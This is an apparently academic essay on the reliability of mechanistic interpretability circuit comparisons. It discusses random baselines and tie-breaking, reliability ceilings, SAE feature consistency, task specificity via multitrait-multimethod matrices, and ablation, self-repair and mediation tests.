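A baseline can rule out only the kinds of coincidence it imitates, as the proof experiments by Sheng and Fu show. Of their nine synthetic Lean tasks, four need one rule, such as combining proofs of $p$ and $q$ into a proof of "$p$ and $q$". The other five combine rules, as in "($p$ and $q$) or $r$". Sheng and Fu varied the names and added irrelevant hypotheses but kept the rules fixed, so they knew the structure of every task in advance. Their models had 8 layers of 128 heads. They mainly compared the ordinary (dense) model with the 75%-sparse one, both after reinforcement learning.

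They scored each head by the number of selected connections that passed through it, and compared the top ten heads in the two models. They did the same for groups of connections, defined by layer, by the types of unit at each end, and by whether the circuits for the simpler tasks included those units. The table gives mean Jaccard indices over 16 matched cases that both models solved and 16 near misses.

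| What they compared | Solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Random baseline: heads drawn uniformly from those observed | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Random baseline: connections drawn, then grouped by head | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| Top ten heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Top ten connection groups | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random baseline: groups drawn uniformly | 0.126 | 0.117 |
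| Random baseline: groups drawn in proportion to their scores | 0.155 | 0.137 |

An index of 0.666 means that the models shared about eight of their ten heads. When ties between equally scored heads were broken at random, the models shared an average of about 0.5 heads per comparison, even though the circuits and scores were the same. The original overlap was far above both random baselines because neither baseline reproduced the original tie-breaking rule, which favoured low-numbered heads in both models. A baseline should therefore follow the entire selection procedure, including how it handles ties.

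For connection groups, the significance of the overlap depends on the baseline. The overlap of 0.163 for the solved cases is significantly above the uniform baseline at the 5% level ($p$ = 0.04). It is not significantly above the weighted baseline ($p$ = 0.32), which accounts for high-scoring groups being more likely to appear in both top tens by chance. At the other sparsity levels (25%, 50% and 90%), the overlap for solved cases was above the weighted baseline, for example 0.326 against 0.186 at 50%.

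Sheng and Fu then scored individual weights with a method adapted from EAP-IG, which produced no ties at the cut-off. The top-ten heads had a mean Jaccard index of 0.00585, equivalent to one shared head in one of the nine tasks, against 0.00534 expected by chance. Ranking the heads by their measured ablation effects gave the same index. However, the original choice of heads was not wholly arbitrary. In the dense model, 31 of the 90 selections (ten heads for each of nine tasks) were among the 100 heads with the largest ablation effects for their task, compared with about 9 expected from a uniform draw. In the sparse model, 46 were. The selected heads were concentrated in particular layers, which may explain part of the excess over a uniform draw.

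The ranking of training conditions by circuit size was more stable. It stayed the same when Sheng and Fu changed how they extracted a circuit, but they warn that this doesn't establish that the same components recur. They also tested one set comparison by ablating, in the sparse model, the units that were in a combined task's circuit but not in the circuits for its simpler parts. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 0.975 to between 0.295 and 0.940, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 0.995 or higher.

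They recommend that every circuit study state:

- which kind of circuit it reports, and the extraction rule and pruning threshold
- the scoring and tie-breaking rules
- the random baseline
- whether a head's query and key sides count as one node or two
- the level of comparison that supports the claim
- any negative controls or tests of where the result stops holding.

Sheng and Fu compare checkpoints rather than granularities. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so two separately trained models could carry out the same step in differently numbered heads and show no overlap. This problem doesn't arise when researchers describe a single network as heads, neurons and features, so the low figures don't measure how well such descriptions agree. The effects of ties, grouping and baselines also apply to comparisons of granularities, because they come from how researchers select and compare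 sets. These comparisons should also state the rule for translating one kind of unit into the other.

### Reliability as a ceiling

If a method gives a different answer on each run, it can't agree closely with another method either. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, writes each score as a true value plus a random error, $X = T + E$. The reliability of $X$ is the share of its variance that comes from the true value:

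$$r_{XX} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

A researcher can estimate it by correlating the scores from two runs. Now let a second method give scores $Y$. Independent errors don't affect the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, but they do increase the variance of each, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one by a factor of $\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$. Dividing by this factor is called the correction for attenuation:

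$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}}$$

Suppose a head analysis has a reliability of 0.9 and a feature analysis, pooled into head scores, has a reliability of 0.5. Even if they measure the same thing, their expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.67. An observed correlation of 0.50 then corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.75.

The correction assumes independent errors, but analyses that share prompts or gradients tend to make the same errors. These shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further, sometimes above 1. The correction can also mislead if the repeated runs don't vary everything that could have changed the result. For features, the SAE must be retrained for each run, because rerunning the attribution on one SAE leaves out the variation between SAEs.

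The formula applies to correlations, not to the Jaccard index. For sets, the simplest check is to run each method twice and report the overlap between its two runs alongside its overlap with the other method. Two methods that find the same circuit with some errors can have a surprisingly low Jaccard index. If the true circuit has 26 heads, and each method reports a random 20 of them plus six wrong heads chosen at random, the methods share about 15.7 heads on average. Their Jaccard index is then about 0.43, although 77% of the heads each method reports are correct.

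### How consistent features and circuits are across runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measured how similar SAEs are when only the random starting point differs. They pair the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing $M$ that gives the highest average similarity:

$$\text{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

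Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' output directions and $n$ is the number of pairs. The score reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with 16,384 features per SAE. Random directions would score roughly 0.15. Earlier work on standard SAEs found that as few as 30% of features recurred.

The 0.80 figure is close to a best case because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. It is also an average over features that differ considerably. For TopK SAEs, similarity rose with how often a feature was active.

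| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Features with similar directions usually had similar meanings. A language model rated how well the labels of paired features matched. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. About 83% of pairs were in the top group. But both the labels and the ratings were automatic, and only 20 pairs per group were rated.

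A feature can be correct even if it doesn't appear in every training run. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data that had 80 true features. The SAEs matched the true features better (0.95) than they matched each other (0.77), because several learned features could represent the same true one, and the ones that did so varied between runs. Two feature circuits might therefore share few units and still describe the same computation.

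If a share $m$ of the features in each of two equally large circuits has a counterpart in the other SAE, the circuits' Jaccard index can't exceed $m/(2-m)$. This ceiling is 0.54 when $m$ is 70% and 0.18 when $m$ is 30%. A circuit made of frequently active features should have a higher ceiling than the average $m$ for the whole SAE implies.

Circuits also vary when the units stay fixed. *CircuitSteer* used the same SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and drew new example prompts from the same pools. Between two draws, the Jaccard index was 0.86 for features and 0.77 for feature connections on a toxicity task, and 0.62 and 0.58 on a sycophancy task. The steering vectors built by averaging the features' directions were more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 on the toxicity task and 0.97 on the sycophancy task, so a summary of a circuit can look much more reproducible than the circuit itself. In vision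 transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated the search with new random seeds on the same data distribution, and 34.5% of all edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a single run can't separate stable structure from noise.

One response is to report only the units that keep reappearing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component of an image classifier only if its estimated probability of inclusion over 1,000 random deletion masks exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The mean Jaccard index between runs was 0.973 over 40 seeds and 100 image classes. The method is designed to produce this stability, which raises the maximum possible agreement with other methods. Stability doesn't make the circuit correct, since Sheng and Fu's rule of favouring low-numbered heads was also perfectly repeatable.

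Chance overlap can also be high within a single model. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same model twice, the top-ten connection groups had a Jaccard index of about 0.8. For the sparse model, random selection from each run's candidates already gave 0.75 to 0.77, so the index was hardly evidence of whether the runs agreed. Rank-biased overlap was more informative because it was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

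### Published cut-offs

Mechanistic Validity, a project that publishes criteria for circuit claims, sets thresholds for good agreement in several documents. *Construct Validity* classes a Jaccard index above 0.6 as strong convergent validity and 0.3 to 0.6 as moderate, with a pass mark of 0.5. *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* limits the pass mark to circuits of up to 20 components, while *D — How to Choose an Instrument* lists 0.5 as strong. For other measures, *F03 — Convergent Validity* requires a Spearman correlation above 0.8 for strong agreement and a kappa above 0.6 for substantial agreement.

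The Jaccard bands are based on three cases: an estimate of about 0.67 for the indirect-object circuit, between patching and a classifier that uses only weights; an observed value near 0 for subject-verb agreement; and a value described only as "high" for induction heads. The bands are conventions, since nobody independently established which circuits were right and so none of the cases gives an error rate.

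The thresholds can also mislead at some granularities. Any two circuits that each include 10 of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks must share at least eight, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.67 and they count as strongly convergent regardless of how the methods chose the blocks. A 20-head circuit contained in a 40-head circuit has a Jaccard index of only 0.5 with it. Two methods that select the same 26 heads but otherwise rank heads randomly have a Spearman correlation of about 0.44, which counts as weak. The protocol in Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* passes a circuit if at least one pair of methods reaches 0.5, so adding methods makes a pass more likely because it adds pairs (five methods give ten).

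The project's reliability standard has a similar problem. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* sets a minimum reliability of 0.7, on the ground that anything lower is more noise than signal. By the formula above, noise exceeds signal only below 0.5. If two methods both have a reliability of 0.7, their expected correlation is at most 0.7, so they would normally miss the 0.8 mark for strong agreement even if they measured exactly the same property.

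The project asks researchers to compare scores with random baselines and to treat disagreement as a finding. Both requirements are sound whatever the cut-off. To calibrate a cut-off, researchers would need many networks with known circuits, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles from written programs. They could run two methods on each network and record how often two wrong circuits score at least 0.6 and how often two correct ones score less. The results would probably differ between heads, neurons and features, since their chance levels and ceilings differ.

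## Checking that the agreement is specific to the task

Two circuits can overlap far more than expected by chance without the overlap providing any evidence about the task. If two methods tend to select the same MLP blocks whatever the prompt, their circuits for the indirect-object task will agree, but each method will also return much the same circuit for addition. To detect this, a researcher has to compare circuits across at least two tasks as well as two methods.

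### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for the same problem in psychology. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and tabulate the correlations between the scores. For circuits, tasks replace traits, discovery methods replace psychological tests, and the entries are overlaps between sets of units instead of correlations across people. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly adapts the matrix to 56 AI benchmarks, using correlations between model rankings.

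The table gives invented Jaccard indices for two tasks (indirect objects and addition) and two methods.

| | Objects, method 1 | Addition, method 1 | Objects, method 2 | Addition, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, method 1 | (0.85) | | | |
| Addition, method 1 | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Objects, method 2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Addition, method 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.70) |

The values in brackets compare two runs of one method on one task, so they measure reliability. The values 0.55 and 0.50 compare two methods on the same task, and 0.20 and 0.25 compare one method's circuits for different tasks. The values 0.10 and 0.12 compare circuits that differ in both task and method.

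Campbell and Fiske first require the same-task values to be clearly above zero, which for circuits means above chance. These values should also exceed those where both task and method differ and, ideally, those where only the task differs. The tasks should also be related to each other in the same way under every method, which a researcher can check only with three or more tasks. The example meets the first three requirements. If 0.20 and 0.25 were instead both 0.70, and 0.10 and 0.12 were both 0.50, the methods would agree on each task as well as before, but they would hardly distinguish one task from the other.

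Psychological measures often fail in this way. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 study of animal drives in which hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured with an activity wheel. Hunger and thirst, both measured with the wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with a repetition of itself (0.83 and 0.92). The wheel scores evidently depended more on the apparatus than on which drive was being measured.

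Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a minimum for convergence. Specificity also depends on the choice of tasks, because a measure can only be shown to differ from the other traits in the matrix. A circuit for indirect objects might be easier to distinguish from one for addition than from one for another copying task. A useful matrix therefore includes both an unrelated task and a closely related one.

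The methods in the matrix can also be analyses at different granularities, once the researcher has translated their results into common units. Translating them into whole MLP blocks can push all the overlaps towards 1, including those between different tasks, so the researcher can see from the matrix that the high agreement is not specific to the task.

### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

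In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks in five models. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. For each task, they scored the units on 1,000 training examples with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and measured accuracy on 200 other examples.

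They built each task's circuit in two steps. The circuit $C_i$ for example $i$ contains the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these example circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Their measure of necessity differs from the one defined earlier because it uses accuracy and subtracts the damage from a random control. The control has as many units as the circuit, of the same types, but none of the circuit's own. If $\text{acc}(U)$ is the accuracy after setting the units in $U$ to zero, then

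$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(S_{\text{control}}) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is the drop from the task's own circuit minus the average drop from the other five:

$$\text{Gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose a model normally scores 90% on a task. Its accuracy falls to 30% without the task's own circuit, to 75% without a random control set, and to an average of 35% without another task's circuit. Necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5, so the circuit matters much more than the random set. But the specificity gap is only 60 − 55 = 5 points, because removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy almost as much.

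### Results for components and neurons

The table gives the median reuse and the mean of the other measures over all models and tasks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

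Component circuits are consistent from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. RelP's 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are about 13 points. The other three models have gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Larger neuron circuits are also less specific than smaller ones. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example, the gaps fell to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP.

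High reuse is weak evidence of a task mechanism. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, through about 4 trillion training tokens. With a stricter threshold of 95% of examples, component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%. The model's accuracy on addition, ARC and CopyColors was near chance for most of the main training run, including that early period. The method therefore found consistent "circuits" for tasks the model could not yet do.

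The study covers only models with at most 4 billion parameters and leaves out tasks that require several steps or longer answers, so the contrast may not hold for larger models or those tasks.

### The same results as a matrix

The overlaps between circuits provide most of the cells of a multitrait-multimethod matrix at each granularity.

| Circuits compared | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
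| One task, EAP-IG and RelP | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Two tasks, both EAP-IG | 0.56 | Near zero for most pairs |
| Two tasks, both RelP | About 0.38 | Near zero for most pairs |

Components fail the test because EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap less than either method's circuits for two different tasks. The two methods multiply the same activation differences by different coefficients, so they are less independent than Campbell and Fiske recommend, which should if anything inflate their agreement. Their same-task overlap of 0.23 is well above the 0.05 or so expected from random sets of a tenth of the components. But we can't tell how much of that overlap is specific to the task without knowing how much the two methods' circuits overlap on different tasks.

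The size of the failure depends on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit is limited to 24 of the 234 components, and nearly all the components EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, of which the model has 26. Two circuits of 24 MLP blocks each must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.85 whatever the tasks. Li and Subramani's circuit sizes imply a cross-task overlap of roughly 0.8 in the Gemma models and 0.35 to 0.43 in the others. In the two Llama models, the overlap between methods on the same task ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, so they don't clearly pass the test either.

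Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two methods disagree about one trait: neither method measures it, only one does, or there is no single trait to measure. For components, the higher necessity of EAP-IG's circuits (0.56, against 0.11 for RelP's) doesn't establish the second explanation, because a method that picks blocks needed for every task would also score well. In Gemma-2-2B, the control can't match the circuit in type, because a circuit with 24 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves only two to draw from. The third explanation would mean that the task has no distinctive set of components, only distinctive activity within them.

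Neuron circuits largely pass this check. The overlap of 0.16 between methods on the same task exceeds the overlap between most pairs of tasks. Only the two ARC sets, which are nearly the same task, have a cross-task overlap above 0.19, at 0.35 to 0.56. The margin is small for some tasks, though, because the two methods' neuron circuits overlap by more than 0.3 only on addition.

Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap between tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuit has about 170 neurons for ARC Challenge and 6,900 for CopyColors. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron in the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.025. The specificity gap is better evidence that the neuron circuits differ, because it measures the effect on task performance.

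### Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with SAE features of the residual stream. Feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits.

| EAP-IG on Gemma-2-2B | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91% to 100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

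Neurons and features also give similar results on individual tasks, with specificity gaps that differ by at most 8 percentage points. For both, ablating a task's own circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on CopyColors and the ARC tasks. Ablating another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31%, so these circuits are only partly specific. Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where reuse is 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

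Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, with 226 units on average against 2,242. Much of this difference comes from how Li and Subramani selected units. They took the top 10% of all neurons, which is about 24,000 per example, but for features they took the top 10% of only those with a nonzero score, which is about 1,100 to 3,100. The similar specificity gaps are not evidence that the neurons and features carry out the same computation, because two descriptions can be equally specific and still assign different roles to their units.

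Larger SAEs tend to split a feature into several narrower ones, which could lower reuse. But when Li and Subramani used SAEs with four times as many features on three of the tasks, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. Features therefore remained more consistent than neurons on those tasks.

### Why the indirect-object task survived ablation

The indirect-object task is the main exception to the neuron results. Ablating its own neuron circuit did not change accuracy, so by this test the circuit is neither necessary nor specific.

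One reason may be that the neuron analysis leaves out attention heads, which do most of the computation for the task in GPT-2 small. If the newer models also rely mainly on heads, the neurons common to most examples may add little to what the heads contribute.

But the same thing happened with features of the residual stream, which can also capture what heads write. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%. Li and Subramani then ablated each example's own top 10% of features, and the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the features common to most examples encode the sentence template, while those that determine the name vary by example. If so, a rule that keeps only units found in half the examples would discard the units that determine the answer.

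This explanation is plausible, but the second ablation removed several times as many features as the first, which may account for some of the damage. Ablating a random set of features of the same size would provide a fairer comparison. Researchers could also build separate circuits for prompts with the same correct name. If Li and Subramani are right, name-specific features should recur within each group, and ablating them should reduce performance on that group most.

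### Shared machinery or shared location

All six EAP-IG task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Each circuit contains between 16 and 28 MLP blocks, and random sets of the same sizes would share only about three blocks.

The three heads have fairly general roles. From the last position, head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Head 15.18 sends 74% to the body of the prompt, often to the words that matter for the task, such as the digits in addition (34%) and the names in the indirect-object task (47%). Head 9.21 divides its attention between the beginning marker and the body, where it attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani examined only 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, which make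 up most of the shared set.

Low specificity need not be a defect, since a model may reuse general operations, such as retrieving a word from the context, in many tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) take this view of GPT-2 Medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found that the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects share around 78% of their heads and follow largely the same process. Li and Subramani object that overlap between related tasks can't show whether the tasks share an algorithm or merely need parts that every task needs. Comparing these circuits with one for an unrelated task would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

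Campbell and Fiske note that the distinction between trait and method depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a habit of agreeing with every question distorts some tests, but a researcher may design another test to measure that habit. Similarly, someone interested in general operations can reasonably study the shared components, but agreement about them doesn't support a claim about how the model finds an indirect object.

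An attribution method's bias toward certain components could also produce a shared set. RelP's cross-task overlap falls from about 0.38 to nearly zero when task circuits are restricted to components that appear in every example, while EAP-IG's stays substantial in most models. The shared set therefore depends partly on the method. It is still more than an artefact, because ablating the components shared by two tasks' EAP-IG circuits caused the largest drop on every task except addition. For addition, ablating the components exclusive to its circuit caused the largest drop, removing 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

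Ablation damage can be misleading too. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that setting activations to zero can push a model into states it doesn't normally reach, so accuracy may fall even if the ablated unit is unimportant. Li and Subramani got similar results with mean ablation, which reduces but does not remove this concern.

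If the shared components are real, two tasks may use them for the same operation or for different operations in the same block. The low overlap between neuron circuits suggests different operations, but one general operation, such as looking up facts about a word, could also produce low overlap by using different neurons for different words.

A more direct test is cross-task faithfulness, the faithfulness score of task $B$'s circuit on task $A$. The researcher runs the model on task $A$ and replaces the activations on all connections outside $B$'s circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. If the model scores 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and 1.8 with only $B$'s circuit intact, cross-task faithfulness is (1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8. If $A$'s own circuit also reaches 0.8, $B$'s circuit performs task $A$ equally well. A low score for the circuit of an unrelated task $C$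 would show that not every circuit can perform task $A$.

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can lead to different conclusions about whether tasks share a mechanism. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues compared five formal tasks, which test the form of language (such as grammar), with five functional tasks, which test its use (such as reasoning), in five models. The circuits overlapped little, even among the formal tasks. Yet circuits did better on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type. Here too, low overlap alone doesn't prove that two mechanisms are separate.

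A careful choice of tasks can show whether circuits overlap because the tasks share an operation or because they share wording. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five models the same arithmetic expressions and asked them either to calculate the answer or to spell out the expression. They also presented the same kind of calculation in numerals and in words. Using EAP-IG, they found similar circuits for calculation in both notations, but different circuits for calculating and spelling out. Circuits for arithmetic and for language were largely separate, even when both tasks involved parsing similar structures.

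Kisako and colleagues compared connections between components, whereas Li and Subramani compared the components. Both studies included Gemma-2-2B, so different models aren't the only reason their results differ. A model may use the same MLP blocks for two tasks but through different connections, and comparing only the components would miss that difference. Kisako and colleagues used only one attribution method, so their results cannot show whether a second method would find the same connections for each task.

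## Testing by intervention whether the descriptions share a mechanism

Two circuits can contain the same units without sharing a mechanism, because the model may connect the units differently or send different information through them. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that a name mover head in the indirect-object task can carry entirely different signals on different templates while keeping its role.

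Two circuits can share a mechanism without sharing units, as when neurons continue a computation that a group of attention heads began. Interventions can reveal more than comparing lists of units because they test whether the effect of one set depends on the other.

### Ablating both descriptions together

A researcher who has a head circuit and a feature circuit for the indirect-object task could ablate each one alone and then both together.

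| What the researcher ablates | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | |
| The heads | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The features | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Let $\Delta(A)$ be the drop after ablating the set $A$. The interaction between two sets is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applies this formula to pairs of neurons, but it works for any two sets of components. Here it gives 1.9 − 1.8 − 1.6 = −1.5. Ablating the features causes a drop of 1.6 in the intact model but only 0.1 once the heads are ablated, so most of the effect seems to run through one route that needs both. If the heads and features were on separate routes with additive effects, ablating both would have caused a drop of 3.4.

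The experiment is informative only if it could have had a different result. If the features come from an SAE trained on the output of those same heads, ablating the heads removes most of what the features describe, so a strongly negative interaction is almost automatic. Features from a later MLP block or the residual stream provide a better test.

Saturation can produce the same pattern. If the logit difference is still 1.0 after the researcher ablates every unit, the largest possible drop is about 2.0, and two separate routes could also give a joint drop of 1.9. The researcher therefore needs to measure this baseline before interpreting the interaction. Accuracy is a worse measure than the logit difference here, because it can't fall much further once it reaches chance.

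A later unit that requires two inputs has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron fires only when the heads indicate a repeated name and the features indicate that the sentence needs a name. Removing either signal stops the neuron from firing, so removing both has no further effect. The heads and features then both feed the same neuron, but they carry different information and neither passes its signal through the other.

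### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can also change what the rest of the network does. Wang and colleagues found that removing the main name movers in GPT-2 small barely lowers the logit difference because backup heads take over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have explained the redundancy.

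Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two changes. One is the change in the right token's logit after an ablation. The other is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is removed, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B and repeated the experiment in other models. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70% to every head's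 score, would therefore be wrong for most prompts.

Part of the repair needs no backup unit at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no later units that read its output,

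$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 15, removing a head takes away 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. The effect is smaller in circuit studies that use the logit difference. With a difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the first term is 0.06.

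In the indirect-object task, much of the repair after the name movers are removed comes from the negative name movers suppressing less. These heads lower the logits of names that earlier heads have promoted, so without the name movers they have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) computes each later unit's share of the repair as its change in contribution divided by the total change over all later units. By this measure, the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 39%. Rushing and Nanda describe a counterpart in MLP blocks, where a small set of neurons normally erases part of what earlier units wrote. The neurons that do this vary between prompts, so a neuron circuit averaged over many prompts could easily leave them out.

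Backup heads can produce the pattern in the table even when the heads and the features are on separate routes. Suppose the two routes contribute 1.8 and 1.6, and a backup that contributes 1.5 starts only when both signals are missing. The joint drop is then 3.4 − 1.5 = 1.9, the same as for a single route.

Backup heads can also hide the fact that the features and the main heads lie on a single route. Suppose the features feed the main heads, which add 1.8 to the logit difference, and backup heads that read the same features replace 1.5 of this when the main heads are missing. Ablating the main heads then lowers the logit difference by 0.3, ablating the features lowers it by 1.8, and ablating both lowers it by 1.8. The interaction is only 1.8 − (0.3 + 1.8) = −0.3, although everything the main heads contribute depends on the features. If the researcher ablates the backup heads along with the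 main ones, all three drops become 1.8 and the interaction is −1.8.

Another remedy is to hold suspected backup heads at their values from the clean run. Holding every later unit fixed would be too restrictive, because it would also block the path from the heads to any later features.

### Checking that the units carry task content

A group of units can pass most of these checks without carrying any information about the question. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and chose 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Ablating all 12 lowered the margin between the right and the wrong option by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had no effect on it. The chosen neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to rephrased and new questions.

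But when Yavuz set the neurons to the values they had on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so setting them to zero had removed a signal that every answer depends on. If a head circuit and a feature circuit both depend on such a signal, jointly ablating them to zero will show that they share a route, but that route may be unrelated to which name occurs twice. Replacing activations with values from prompts that have the same form but a different answer avoids this problem.

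### Mediation

A mediation test checks whether an upstream unit acts by changing a downstream one. It can therefore distinguish a chain from two signals that meet at a later unit, which joint ablation can't do. For example, a researcher could use it to test whether a group of heads acts through a feature $f$ in a later layer.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. The logit difference is 3.0 and $f$ has activation 2.0.
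2. Ablate the heads. The logit difference falls to 1.2 and $f$ falls to 0.3.
3. Keep the heads ablated, but set $f$ back to 2.0. The logit difference rises to 2.7.

The share of the heads' effect that returns is

$$\frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{ablated}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{ablated}}} = \frac{2.7 - 1.2}{3.0 - 1.2} = 83\%$$

If the heads and the feature were separate inputs to one later neuron, $f$ would have stayed at 2.0 in step 2, so there would have been nothing to restore.

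The researcher should also run the test in reverse by leaving the heads intact and setting $f$ to 0.3. If the logit difference falls to about 1.5, both results support the conclusion that most of the effect passes through $f$. If it hardly falls, $f$ is enough to restore the answer but the model doesn't depend on it, perhaps because the heads have a second route to the output.

Recovering a high percentage of the heads' effect is weak evidence of a shared mechanism if the mediator is too broad. Restoring the whole residual stream just after the heads, at every position, recovers 100% of their effect in any network, because their entire effect passes through it. Restoring several hundred features at once is nearly as broad an intervention. A fair comparison would be to restore an equally large random set of features whose activations had changed by similar amounts.

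### When the heads change and the algorithm stays

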